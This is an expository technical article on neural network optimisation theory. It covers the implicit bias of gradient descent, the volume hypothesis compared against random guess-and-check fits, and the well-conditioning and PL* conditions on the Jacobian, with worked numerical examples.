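The distance from θ₀ to the closest perfect fit is at most the norm of the initial error vector divided by the smallest singular value of J. If that singular value is well above zero, as the well-conditioning hypothesis assumes, there is a perfect fit nearby, although it may still predict badly on new data.

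Stochastic gradient descent ends at the same point if it converges, since the gradient on a small batch is also a combination of rows. Other optimisers can leave the row space. With a single training input (1, 2) and label 5, every perfect fit satisfies θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5. Gradient descent from zero moves in the direction (1, 2) and ends at θ = (1, 2). Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Here, both parameters therefore move at the same speed and end at about (1.67, 1.67). For the new input (1, 0), the gradient descent fit predicts 1 and the Adam fit predicts about 1.67.

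### The kernel regime

Near the random initialisation θ₀, a network's outputs are approximately f(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀). In the kernel regime, J hardly changes during training, so the approximation holds throughout. Every update then lies in nearly the same row space, and gradient descent ends close to the perfect fit nearest to θ₀.

Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, show why a bound on generalisation can be independent of the number of parameters. They study two-class problems and networks with one wide hidden layer. If the derivatives of the output at initialisation separate the two classes with a gap γ, then some parameter setting with training loss ε lies within a distance of roughly (constant + ln(1/ε))/γ from initialisation, for any width above a minimum. Their bound on the difference between test and training loss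 is of the order of that distance squared over n, plus one over the number of training steps, and does not contain p. Their optimiser is designed to find flat regions of the loss, but the theorem also covers ordinary gradient descent, which is the case where the search radius is zero.

### The largest margin in classification

A classifier trained with cross-entropy can keep lowering its loss by making its parameters larger, even once it gets every training example right. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can settle. In the basic theorem, Soudry and colleagues (2018) showed that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent converges in direction to the separating classifier with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural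 Collapse* (2021) reviews earlier work and reports a bias towards small weights under squared loss and towards large margins under logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes.

This happens because of how the gradient weights the examples. An example's score is the classifier's output, with its sign flipped for the negative class, so a positive score is correct. Once the score s is large, the example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−s). If two examples have scores of 1 and 2, then after the parameters grow tenfold their scores are 10 and 20, and the second example counts about 22,000 times less than the first. The examples nearest the boundary therefore end up controlling the direction. The process is slow because the length of the parameter vector grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps.

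The largest-margin direction is the direction of the parameter vector with the smallest norm that gives every training example a score of at least 1. It is therefore the classification counterpart of the minimum-norm solution, except that in the linear model the starting point does not affect the final direction.

### When the network learns features

Both arguments rely on a fixed J. In the feature-learning regime, each update is still a combination of the rows of J, but those rows change during training, so the sum of the updates need not lie in any one row space. The final setting therefore need not be the closest fit or the one with the largest margin.

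A small change to the example with input (1, 2) and label 5 illustrates this. Write each weight as wᵢ = uᵢ² − c², train u₁ and u₂ instead of the weights, and start both at c, so that the initial output is zero. The model is still linear in its input, but J now depends on u. With very small steps of gradient descent, the result depends on c:

| Starting value c | Growth of the two entries of J | Final weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
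|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% and 1% | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 13-fold and 158-fold | (0.02, 2.49) | 0.02 |

The large start gives the minimum-norm weights, as in the kernel regime. With the small start, the parameter with the strongest effect on the output grows fastest, which strengthens its effect further, so the fit relies almost entirely on one input coordinate. Which fit is better depends on the true function. If only the second coordinate matters, the small start gives a much better fit. Once the network learns features, penalties on large weights can also change which fit training reaches.

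### Do most perfect fits already predict well?

Some researchers think the optimiser hardly matters. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training one image network with 11 gradient methods and two that do not follow the gradient. All 13 trained networks generalised far better than a linear model, which suggests that much of this generalisation comes from the shape of the loss.

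In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues took this idea to its extreme in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with a procedure called guess-and-check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats until a draw classifies all of them correctly. Because guess-and-check has no preference among perfect fits, any skill at new examples must come from the share of parameter space occupied by fits that generalise well. The volume hypothesis is the proposal that these fits take up far more volume than those that generalise badly.

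The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with over 10,000 parameters and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. Chiang and colleagues checked that this network can fit its training images perfectly while misclassifying 10,000 test images, so bad fits exist. Guess-and-check still performed about as well as stochastic gradient descent, but only when the networks compared had similar training loss after their weights were rescaled. Without that restriction, gradient descent did much better. Guess-and-check was impractical for larger training sets because random guessing labels all 32 images correctly only about once in four billion tries.

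In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that the starting weights had lowered gradient descent's test accuracy. Weights between −1 and 1 produce very large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, and training stalls with a small margin. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from such weights averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy did not change, because rescaling a layer of this network never changes its classifications. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess-and-check had found, and it improved almost all of them. Good fits were therefore a small minority of the perfect fits, at least for tiny training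 sets.

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used more data and got a different result. It estimated volumes in parameter space with simulation methods from physics, and found that at low training loss the most common parameter settings generally predicted at least as well as those from stochastic gradient descent. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

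*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tried to reconcile the two findings. It studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, using a random walk that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. This made it possible to estimate how many settings of the weights give each combination, including very rare ones. The table gives the results for the paper's basic network, which has 75,958 weights and ten outputs. "Typical fit" means the most common test accuracy among settings that classify every training image correctly. The last column, calculated from the paper's accuracies, is the typical fit's error divided by gradient descent's error.

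| Dataset | Training images | Typical fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

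Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grow. This is true in percentage points, but the error rates of gradient descent and the typical fit converged in relative terms only on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the typical fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so part of the shrinking gap just reflects that both methods improved.

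### How common are good fits in a linear classifier?

Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, answer the question exactly for linear classifiers, which separate two classes by a flat boundary. In one of their two models, each class forms a Gaussian cloud in p dimensions, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin. A classifier is a direction θ, and its test error depends only on its overlap with the direction between the centres, where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. Chen and El Alaoui consider every direction that classifies all n training examples correctly, and let n and p grow together with n/p fixed at a small value.

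They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of these perfect classifiers have almost the same overlap, and hence almost the same test error. For small n/p, the typical overlap is at most proportional to n/p. In their other model, where the labels are a noisy function of a single Gaussian cloud, a known efficient algorithm achieves an overlap of order √(n/p), which is far larger. In simulations with p = 3,000, gradient descent did better than the typical perfect classifier at every n/p they tried, from 0.01 to 1. Fits as good as those of gradient descent are therefore extremely rare in this setting.

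The row-space argument explains the difference. Take 30 examples in 3,000 dimensions, with each centre at a distance of 5 from the origin and noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The first step of gradient descent from zero points along the sum of the training inputs, with signs flipped for the negative class. That direction already classifies all 30 examples correctly, and its overlap of about 0.45 gives a test error of about 1.3%. Chen and El Alaoui's equations give a typical perfect classifier an overlap of about 0.035, for a test error of about 43%. Such a classifier has about 99% of its squared length in the 2,970 directions orthogonal to all the training inputs, where its orientation is random, while gradient descent from zero never moves in those directions.

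Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney analysed the same Gaussian model in 2021 and concluded that good classifiers are abundant. Chen and El Alaoui confirm one of their conjectures, that the error of a random perfect classifier concentrates around a typical value. They trace the disagreement over abundance to the 2021 analysis's assumption about the matrix of dot products between training inputs. This assumption can hold only if the distance between the class centres grows with the dimension, which makes the classes so easy to separate that even a typical perfect classifier does well. The advantage of gradient descent also fades as n/p grows, because perfect classifiers differ less from one another when there are more data.

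### Wide models and deep models

Width and depth have different effects on which perfect fit training chooses. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved this for matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a network, in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025). The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix, and the training examples are a few linear measurements of its entries. The model's estimate is a product of several weight matrices, optionally with a nonlinear function between them. The depth is the number of matrices, and the width is their inner dimension. The test loss is the error on combinations of entries that the training measurements do not cover.

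The first theorem shows that as the width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better at the test measurements than a random draw that ignores the data. It applies to activation functions that are symmetric about the origin, such as the linear function or tanh, when guess-and-check accepts any training loss below a fixed threshold. A product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, so fitting the measured part gives no information about the rest. For gradient descent on a linear model of depth two, with suitable measurements and a small random start, an earlier theorem guarantees a low test loss with a probability that tends to one as the width grows. Together, the two theorems give the first proof of a case where guess-and-check is worse than gradient descent.

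The second theorem, on depth, assumes a linear model, a true matrix of rank one and random weights rescaled so that their product has length one. Under these assumptions, the probability that guess-and-check fits the measurements but misses the true matrix shrinks at least as fast as one over the depth. In a product of many random matrices, the largest singular value outgrows all the others, so nearly every draw is close to rank one. Few matrices of rank one fit the measurements, and all of them are close to the true matrix. Depth helps here because the true matrix also has rank one. The theorem does not cover higher ranks. Experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems.

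Results for actual networks are fairly consistent on the effect of width. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks trained by stochastic gradient descent had larger margins and better test accuracy. With guess-and-check, width made little difference to either and did not change the chance of finding a fit. Pakman and colleagues found that typical fits improved with width, but usually by only one to three percentage points.

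Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random perfect fits can be good in wide ReLU networks too, provided there is enough data and a much smaller network could explain it. They embed the small network in the large one and give every surplus unit a strongly negative offset, so that it outputs zero. The weights on the outputs of these silent units can then take any value. If a layer of 1,000 units contains a 10-unit network, about 99% of the weights between it and the next such layer are free. The near-copies of the small network therefore fill a huge volume. The test error of a random perfect fit is at most of the order of

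(small width × small depth × large width × large depth) / n,

apart from logarithmic factors. For a network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 3, the numerator is 90,000, while the large network has over two million parameters. Madhow and Wang extend the bound to data with some wrong labels, at the cost of an extra term that grows with their number. The bound gets worse as the large network gets wider, so it does not contradict the matrix-factorisation theorem, in which the width grows while the data stay fixed.

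For wide models with limited data, then, the fit that training finds depends mostly on the optimiser, and the volume of parameter space a fit occupies is a poor predictor. The architecture still matters because it determines J at initialisation, and therefore which functions gradient descent can reach with small parameter changes. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that guess-and-check still succeeded after a change of loss function, but not after a switch to an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. The volume of good fits therefore also depends on the architecture.

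In deep models, the architecture appears to have more influence, which can be helpful or harmful. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) found that the perfect fits with the largest volume had high test accuracy on a toy task of separating two-dimensional spirals, and that this accuracy rose with depth. On Peleg and Hein's small image sets, extra layers always made guess-and-check worse, and made gradient descent worse or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture because both methods followed similar trends. Pakman and colleagues found that depth had mixed effects. Extra depth concentrates the volume on certain kinds of function, which improves predictions only if the true function is one of them.

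## What does the well-conditioning hypothesis say?

The well-conditioning hypothesis is that in a heavily overparameterised network, J has full row rank and no singular value close to zero. A modest parameter change can then correct any small pattern of training errors, which is a reason to expect gradient descent to reach one of the perfect fits. No single paper seems to define the phrase, and the claim usually appears as the PL* condition, as uniform conditioning of the tangent kernel, or as an assumption on the smallest singular value of J.

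### Four versions of the claim

The hypothesis comes in several strengths, and some are much easier to believe than others.

| Version | Claim | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | J has rank N at almost every parameter setting | Some small parameter change produces any desired small change in the training outputs |
| 2 | At a random initialisation, the smallest singular value of J is very likely to be at least some c > 0 | The parameter change needed is not too large |
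| 3 | The bound c holds at every point on the training path | Training reaches a perfect fit, and the loss shrinks exponentially |
| 4 | The condition number of J also stays close to 1 | All patterns of error shrink at about the same speed |

In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021) come closest to stating the hypothesis formally. They call a model μ-uniformly conditioned on a region of parameter space if the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ everywhere in that region. When the region contains the training path, this is version 3 with c = √μ. In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) make the stronger assumption that the singular values are bounded below and above, both along the path and near every perfect fit.

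The constant c means little unless the size of the outputs is fixed, because multiplying all the outputs by ten multiplies every singular value by ten without changing anything of substance. Such rescaling does not change the condition number. A useful bound on the singular values must also not shrink as the network grows.

Version 1 is false for ReLU networks if "almost every" means "all but a set of zero volume". In a network with one hidden layer and no offsets, half of all possible weight directions make a hidden unit output zero for a given training input. With 100 hidden units, all of them output zero for that input on a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, of parameter space, and the input's row of J is zero there. This region has positive volume but hardly matters in practice. For activation functions such as tanh, which have a convergent power series around every point, the determinant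 of K is either zero everywhere or nonzero almost everywhere, so version 1 holds if J has full row rank at a single parameter setting.

Version 1 is weaker than version 2 because it concerns only the rank. Montúfar (2024) suggests in a lecture that theorists can avoid excessive overparameterisation by working with the rank of J instead of the smallest eigenvalue of K. But without a bound on the singular values, training can be arbitrarily slow.

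The case for version 4 comes from random matrices. If the entries of J were independent Gaussian numbers, its condition number would be about 1.2 at p/N = 100. Liu and colleagues use a Gaussian matrix to illustrate how overparameterisation improves conditioning, but note that such a matrix need not be the Jacobian of any actual model.

A real network falls short of version 4 even on ideal data. Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, no offsets, standard Gaussian weights and an output divided by the square root of the width. As the width grows, K approaches a fixed matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1/(2π), or about 0.16, everywhere else. The off-diagonal entries are positive because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the hidden outputs for any two inputs have a positive inner product. The fixed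 matrix has one eigenvalue of about 160 and 999 of about 0.84.

The smallest singular value of J is therefore about 0.92, which is well above zero, but the condition number is about 14. With 50,000 such inputs, the condition number would be about 97. Making the network wider would not lower it, because K has already reached its limit. So version 2 can hold by a wide margin where version 4 fails, and more data make the failure worse.

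### Counting the ways to lose rank

The usual argument for version 1 relies on counting equations. Suppose the first N − 1 rows of an N-by-p matrix are independent, so they span N − 1 of the p dimensions. The matrix loses rank only if the last row lies in that span, which requires its entries to satisfy p − N + 1 equations. This number is the codimension of the set of rank-deficient matrices. If J varies with the parameters in a typical way, the set of parameter settings where J is rank-deficient should have the same codimension.

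With one training output, J is a single row, and it loses rank only where all p derivatives are zero. If there are two parameters, the codimension is 2, so the bad settings are isolated points in a plane. When p = N, the codimension is 1, and the bad settings form surfaces that a training path can run into. Adding one parameter raises the codimension to 2, and a typical path then misses the bad settings, much as a typical curve in three-dimensional space misses a given line. For the network with one hidden layer of 512 units on CIFAR-10, the codimension would be 709,867.

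Parameters close to the set where K is singular should also become rarer as the set's codimension q grows, because the share of a bounded region within a small distance ε of a smooth set of codimension q shrinks like ε^q. Liu and colleagues conclude that K should have eigenvalues well above zero across most, but not all, of parameter space. This argument is a heuristic, and Belkin also presents the conclusion as an expectation. The count gives no value for c, and it treats J as if its entries could vary freely.

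A network's p parameters determine all N × p entries of J, and the architecture can force relations among the rows. Two identical training inputs have identical rows, however large p is. If their labels differ, no parameter setting fits both labels.

The count can be far off for a network with no nonlinearity. With 10 input coordinates, 1,000 hidden units and one output, such a network has p = 11,000 parameters, and for 20 training examples the count gives a codimension of 10,981. But the two layers multiply out to only 10 numbers, one per input coordinate, so the rank of J never exceeds 10. Full rank would be 20, so J is rank-deficient at every parameter setting.

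Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, describe it as a heuristic that J generically has full rank in the large-parameter limit, and they give further ways that structure can prevent full rank. If all the weights and offsets are zero, J can have rank 1, because the only available change moves every output by the same amount. Extra layers give J more ways to lose rank.

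They also prove that the heuristic is right for networks with one output, smooth and strictly increasing activation functions, and hidden layers as wide as the input, provided the training inputs are linearly independent. In this case, J has full row rank whenever every weight matrix after the first has full rank, as almost all matrices do.

The proof uses the derivatives of the output with respect to the first-layer weights. Each derivative is the output's sensitivity to a hidden unit's total input, multiplied by one coordinate of the training input. A linear relation among the rows of J would therefore imply a linear relation among the training inputs, unless some example's output had zero sensitivity to every first-layer hidden unit. Full-rank later layers rule out that exception.

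Inputs can be linearly independent only if they have at least as many coordinates as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, so the theorem does not apply to it. Chen and Moore acknowledge that plain linear regression could fit any data that meet their condition, so a deep network is not needed to fit them.

Even where the theorem applies, the count greatly overestimates the codimension. With 50 examples of 100 coordinates each, one hidden layer of 100 units and no output offset, the network has 10,200 parameters and the count gives a codimension of 10,151. But J loses rank only if all 100 output weights are zero and the hidden outputs are linearly dependent. These are 100 and 51 conditions, so the true codimension is 151. J is still overwhelmingly likely to have full rank at a random setting, but the set where it loses rank is much larger than the count implies.

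Deep networks can also have full rank but very poor conditioning, so version 1 can hold while version 2 fails. The derivative with respect to an early weight has one activation slope as a factor for each later layer. Chen and Moore note that these slopes can be arbitrarily small for a smoothed ReLU, so conditioning can get worse with depth. For example, ten slopes of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻¹⁰.

### From a full-rank Jacobian to a perfect fit

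With squared loss L = ½‖r‖², where r is the list of training errors, the gradient is Jᵀr. If J has full row rank, its N rows are independent, so Jᵀr can be zero only if r is zero. Every stationary point where J has full row rank therefore fits the training data perfectly, so bad local minima and saddle points can exist only where J does not have full row rank.

Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2024), in *Gradient flow in parameter space is equivalent to linear interpolation*, put this the other way round. If gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero) stops before an overparameterised model fits the data, J has lost rank at the stopping point.

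But training may never reach a stationary point. One example is a model with two parameters, a single output e^(θ₁+θ₂) and a training label of −1. Both derivatives are positive everywhere, so J has full row rank at every parameter setting. However, the output is always positive, so the model cannot fit the label exactly. Gradient flow pushes the parameters towards minus infinity. As it does, the smallest singular value of J tends to zero, and the loss falls towards ½ but never below it. Even the strictest form of version 1 therefore does not guarantee that training can fit the data.

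Version 3 closes this gap. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ, then

½‖∇L‖² = ½ rᵀJJᵀr = ½ rᵀKr ≥ ½μ‖r‖² = μL.

The resulting inequality, ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL, is the PL* condition. PL stands for Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz, who studied a similar inequality with L minus its minimum value in place of L on the right. In PL*, the minimum is taken to be zero, so one can check the condition at a point without knowing the rest of the loss surface.

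Under gradient flow, the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖², and PL* implies that this rate is at least 2μL. The loss at time t is therefore at most L(0)e^(−2μt). This result holds even if J and K change a lot during training, as long as the lower bound continues to hold. Zhao (2026) makes the same point in *From Approximation to Emergence*, where fitting the data with a changing kernel depends on whether the bound continues to hold.

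The size of μ strongly affects how quickly the loss is guaranteed to fall. In the example with perpendicular inputs, μ = 0.84 would cut the loss by a factor of a million in about 8 units of time. For the near-duplicate inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0), the smallest eigenvalue of K is about 0.00005, and guaranteeing the same reduction takes about 138,000 units. Actual gradient descent also needs a learning rate below about 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K, so the number of steps grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is the square of the condition number of J. Version 4 would add that plain gradient descent needs only a handful of steps.

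There is some circularity in assuming a bound along a path that depends on the model being trained. A limit on the length of the path removes it. The parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖, and PL* implies

d√L/dt = −‖∇L‖²/(2√L) ≤ −√(μ/2) ‖∇L‖.

Adding this up over time shows that the whole path is no longer than ‖r₀‖/√μ, where r₀ is the initial list of errors. If the bound holds throughout a ball of that radius around the starting point, gradient flow cannot leave the ball, and the ball must contain a perfect fit. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for gradient descent with finite steps, in a larger ball. Conditioning outside the ball has no effect on training. Theorems about wide networks establish the bound in such a ball by showing that J hardly changes inside it.

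The PL* condition can hold even if J is not nearly constant. Suppose a network passes each output through one more function whose slope is always at least ρ > 0. If that function is curved, K does not stay constant, even in a very wide network. Liu and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least ρ² times what it was without the extra function, so the PL* condition still holds. Version 3 is a weaker requirement than the kernel regime, and it allows feature learning.

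J must have full row rank for PL* to hold for every possible set of labels. If K has a zero eigenvalue at some parameter setting, one can choose labels that put the whole error along the corresponding eigenvector, and the gradient there is then zero. Fitting a particular set of labels does not require full row rank. For example, two identical images with the same label make J rank-deficient everywhere, but a network can still fit both. So the fact that a network fits its real labels does not prove that J has full row rank.

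Liu and colleagues also define a weaker condition for models that are not quite overparameterised. Under this condition, the PL* inequality needs to hold only while the loss is above some level ε, and training reaches that level even if no perfect fit exists. They conjecture that many large systems satisfy this condition until engineers stop training them.

### The shape of the set of perfect fits

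Where J has full row rank, the perfect fits form a smooth surface of dimension p − N. The directions v along this surface are those with Jv = 0, which leave the training outputs unchanged to first order.

For a nonlinear model, the surface of perfect fits is usually curved. Liu and colleagues show that the loss is therefore not convex in any neighbourhood of a typical perfect fit, however small. A convex loss that is zero at two points is also zero on the line between them, but the midpoint between two fits on a curved surface usually lies off the surface. Much of classical optimisation theory relies on convexity, but PL* works here because it does not require the set of fits to be flat.

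A two-parameter model shows most of this behaviour. Its output is f(x; θ) = θ₁θ₂x, and it has one training example, with x = 1. Then N = 1, p = 2, J = (θ₂, θ₁) and K = θ₁² + θ₂². J loses rank only at the origin, which matches the predicted codimension of 2.

With a label of 1, the perfect fits lie on the hyperbola θ₁θ₂ = 1, which has two smooth branches. The fits (1, 1) and (2, ½) have the midpoint (1.5, 0.75), where the output is 1.125 rather than 1, so the loss is not convex. On the hyperbola, K = θ₁² + 1/θ₁², which has a minimum of 2 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but no upper limit. The model therefore violates the upper bound that Whittle and colleagues assume near every perfect fit, although they use this model to illustrate their theory.

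The origin is also a stationary point. The output there is 0 and the loss is ½, but J is zero, so the gradient vanishes. The origin is a saddle point because the loss falls in the direction (1, 1) and rises in the direction (1, −1).

Whether training gets caught there depends on the start. Gradient flow keeps the quantity D = θ₁² − θ₂² constant, and at every point

K = √(D² + 4(θ₁θ₂)²).

K is therefore smallest when the output is closest to zero. The table follows four starting points with the label 1.

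| Start (θ₁, θ₂) | K at the start | Lowest K on the path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4.00 | 4.00 | Perfect fit, where K = 4.47 |
| (1, −0.9) | 1.81 | 0.19 | Perfect fit, where K = 2.01 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.02 | Perfect fit at (1, 1), where K = 2 |
| (1, −1) | 2.00 | Tends to 0 | Approaches the origin, loss tends to ½ |

The start at (1, −1) is better conditioned than the one at (1, −0.9), but training reaches a fit only from (1, −0.9). From either point, the output has to rise from a negative value through zero, where K equals |D|. For the start at (1, −1), D is zero, so K falls to zero as the output does. Good conditioning at initialisation does not guarantee good conditioning along the path, and version 3 therefore adds something to version 2. Conversely, the third start is badly conditioned at first, but its conditioning improves during training.

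With a label of 0 instead, the perfect fits satisfy θ₁θ₂ = 0. They form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, where J vanishes. The set of perfect fits is a smooth curve near every point except the origin. Starting from (1, 1), gradient flow moves toward the origin, and the loss at time t is 1/(2(2t + 1)²). Reducing the loss by a factor of a million takes about 500 units of time, compared with fewer than 4 on a path where K stays at or above 2.

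J does not depend on the label, but the label determines which parameter settings are perfect fits, and so how well conditioned J is at those fits. For networks with infinitely smooth activation functions, Sard's theorem implies that for almost every list of labels, J has full row rank at any perfect fits that exist, as it does here for the label 1. The theorem allows exceptions, which could include lists of class labels that are exactly 0 or 1.

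### Straight-line motion in output space

The same facts look simpler from the side of the outputs. Let z be the list of N training outputs and y the list of labels. Under gradient flow,

dz/dt = −K(z − y).

If K were the identity matrix, the outputs would move straight towards the labels. In general, K bends the path. Suppose there are two outputs, each with an error of 1, and K is a constant diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01. After 5 units of time, the errors are about 0.007 and 0.95, so the first output is almost right while the second has hardly moved.

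Chen and Muñoz Ewald change the parameter update to remove this distortion. They replace the gradient ∇L by (JᵀJ)⁺∇L, where the symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on every direction that the matrix does not send to zero. As long as J has full row rank and the parameters stay finite, the outputs then follow

dz/dt = −(z − y), so z(t) = y + e^(−t)(z(0) − y).

Every error shrinks by the same factor, and the outputs move in a straight line from their starting values towards the labels. In the example with two outputs, both errors would be 0.007 after 5 units of time.

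Their main theorem connects the two methods. For each α between 0 and 1, consider the update

dθ/dt = −[α(JᵀJ)⁺ + (1 − α)I]∇L.

At α = 0 this is ordinary gradient flow, and at α = 1 it is the modified flow. Changing α continuously deforms one flow into the other while keeping the same stationary points. This is a weaker equivalence than the paper's title may suggest. Ordinary gradient flow still follows a curved path in output space, and the two flows can end at different perfect fits. The modified flow also doesn't always reach the labels, even if J never loses rank. In the model with output e^(θ₁+θ₂) and label −1, it drives the output to 0 in a finite time while the parameters go to minus infinity, and the flow cannot continue past that time.

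When J loses rank, the outputs can move only within the range of J, and Chen and Muñoz Ewald derive a formula for how far they deviate from the line. In the two-parameter model, for example, a modified flow that starts at (1, −1) with the label 1 has to raise the output from −1 to 1. The output reaches 0 after ln 2 (about 0.69) units of time, but the parameters are then at the origin, where no small change in them affects the output to first order. Ordinary gradient flow approaches the same point but never reaches it.

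Practical training takes finite steps, usually with some randomness. Chen and Moore argue that these steps will almost surely jump over a set of zero volume where J loses rank. They add that gradient flow may then be a poor model of the rest of training, because its continuous path would have turned at this barrier instead of crossing it.

### Why the hypothesis does not explain generalisation

A bound that holds throughout a large enough ball guarantees a perfect fit to any labels, including random ones. The hypothesis therefore cannot by itself explain why a network trained on true labels predicts well on new data.

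If the hypothesis still holds after we add one more input to the training set, the training labels do little to determine the network's prediction for that input. With one output for the new input, J has N + 1 rows. If this larger J also has full row rank, some parameter change moves the new prediction while leaving all N training outputs fixed to first order. If the larger system is also well conditioned throughout a large enough ball, the network can fit the N training labels together with any label within a wide range for the new input. The new prediction then depends on which of these perfect fits training selects.

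The model θ₁θ₂x avoids this problem because it does not satisfy the hypothesis on a larger dataset. For the inputs x = 1 and x = 2, the rows of J are (θ₂, θ₁) and (2θ₂, 2θ₁), so J has rank at most 1. Every point on the hyperbola fits the label 1 at x = 1 and predicts 2 at x = 2. If the true function is y = x, the model generalises perfectly from one example, but it cannot fit the labels 1 and 5 at these two inputs.

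## How wide must a network be for the hypothesis to be proved?

J can have full row rank only if there are at least as many parameters as equations. The first proofs of versions 2 and 3 needed far more parameters than that. Recent proofs of version 2 come within logarithmic factors of the minimum, but only for inputs that are well spread out in many dimensions. Nearly all the theorems concern networks with one output, so N = n unless stated otherwise.

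### The standard proof for one hidden layer

The proof concerns a network with m hidden ReLU units, no biases and inputs of norm 1. Training adjusts only the hidden weights, while the output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1. The network's output is the weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, divided by √m. The tangent kernel is an average over the units, K = (K₁ + … + K_m)/m. The entry of K_j for two training inputs is their dot product if unit j is active on both, and zero otherwise. Since the hidden weights are drawn independently at random, K approaches a fixed matrix K∞ as m grows. The proof first shows that λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of K∞, is positive, then that K is close enough to K∞ at some finite width.

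In the first step, z is any list of n numbers. Then zᵀK∞z is the average, over random weight vectors w, of the squared length of Σ zᵢxᵢ, where the sum runs over the inputs with w · xᵢ > 0. If this average is zero, the sum must be zero for almost every w. When w crosses into the region w · x₁ > 0 at a point that lies on no other input's boundary, this adds only z₁x₁ to the sum, so z₁ must be zero. The same argument works for every other input. Suitable crossing points exist whenever no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin. If the units have offsets, the inputs only need to be distinct, because an offset acts like an extra input coordinate fixed at 1.

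A crude version of the second step notes that each entry of K is typically within about 1/√m of its limit. Across an n-by-n matrix, such errors can shift an eigenvalue by up to about n/√m, so m must exceed roughly n²/λ₀². A matrix Chernoff bound does better. It uses the fact that no K_j has a negative eigenvalue, so that only an unlucky shortage of useful units can make the smallest eigenvalue of K too low. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026), a study of networks that solve differential equations, uses this bound to obtain an explicit width. At initialisation it requires

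m ≥ R ln(n/ε) / (0.034 λ₀),

where R is the largest eigenvalue that any one unit's K_j can have and ε is the allowed probability of failure. The smallest eigenvalue of K is then at least ¾λ₀.

For 50,000 random inputs with 3,072 coordinates each, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, R is at most about 25 and λ₀ is about 0.22. With a failure probability of 1%, the formula requires about 50,000 hidden units, or 160 million weights. This is far more than networks need in practice to memorise a dataset of this size. Real images are also not spread out like random inputs.

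### How the requirement fell

Proving that training reaches a perfect fit also requires showing that K stays well conditioned as the parameters move, which usually takes more width. One of the first such proofs, by Du and colleagues (2019), needed a width of order n⁶ for a single hidden ReLU layer. With 50,000 examples, that is about 10²⁸ units.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, reduced the requirement to p of order n² for one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and somewhat more for ReLU. For 50,000 examples, n² is 2.5 billion. Their main theorem requires the inputs to be linearly independent once each is replaced by the list of all products of two of its coordinates, which limits n to d(d + 1)/2 for inputs of dimension d. In their experiments, gradient descent fitted random labels once p exceeded n by a constant factor, so the n² requirement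 seems to come from the method of proof.

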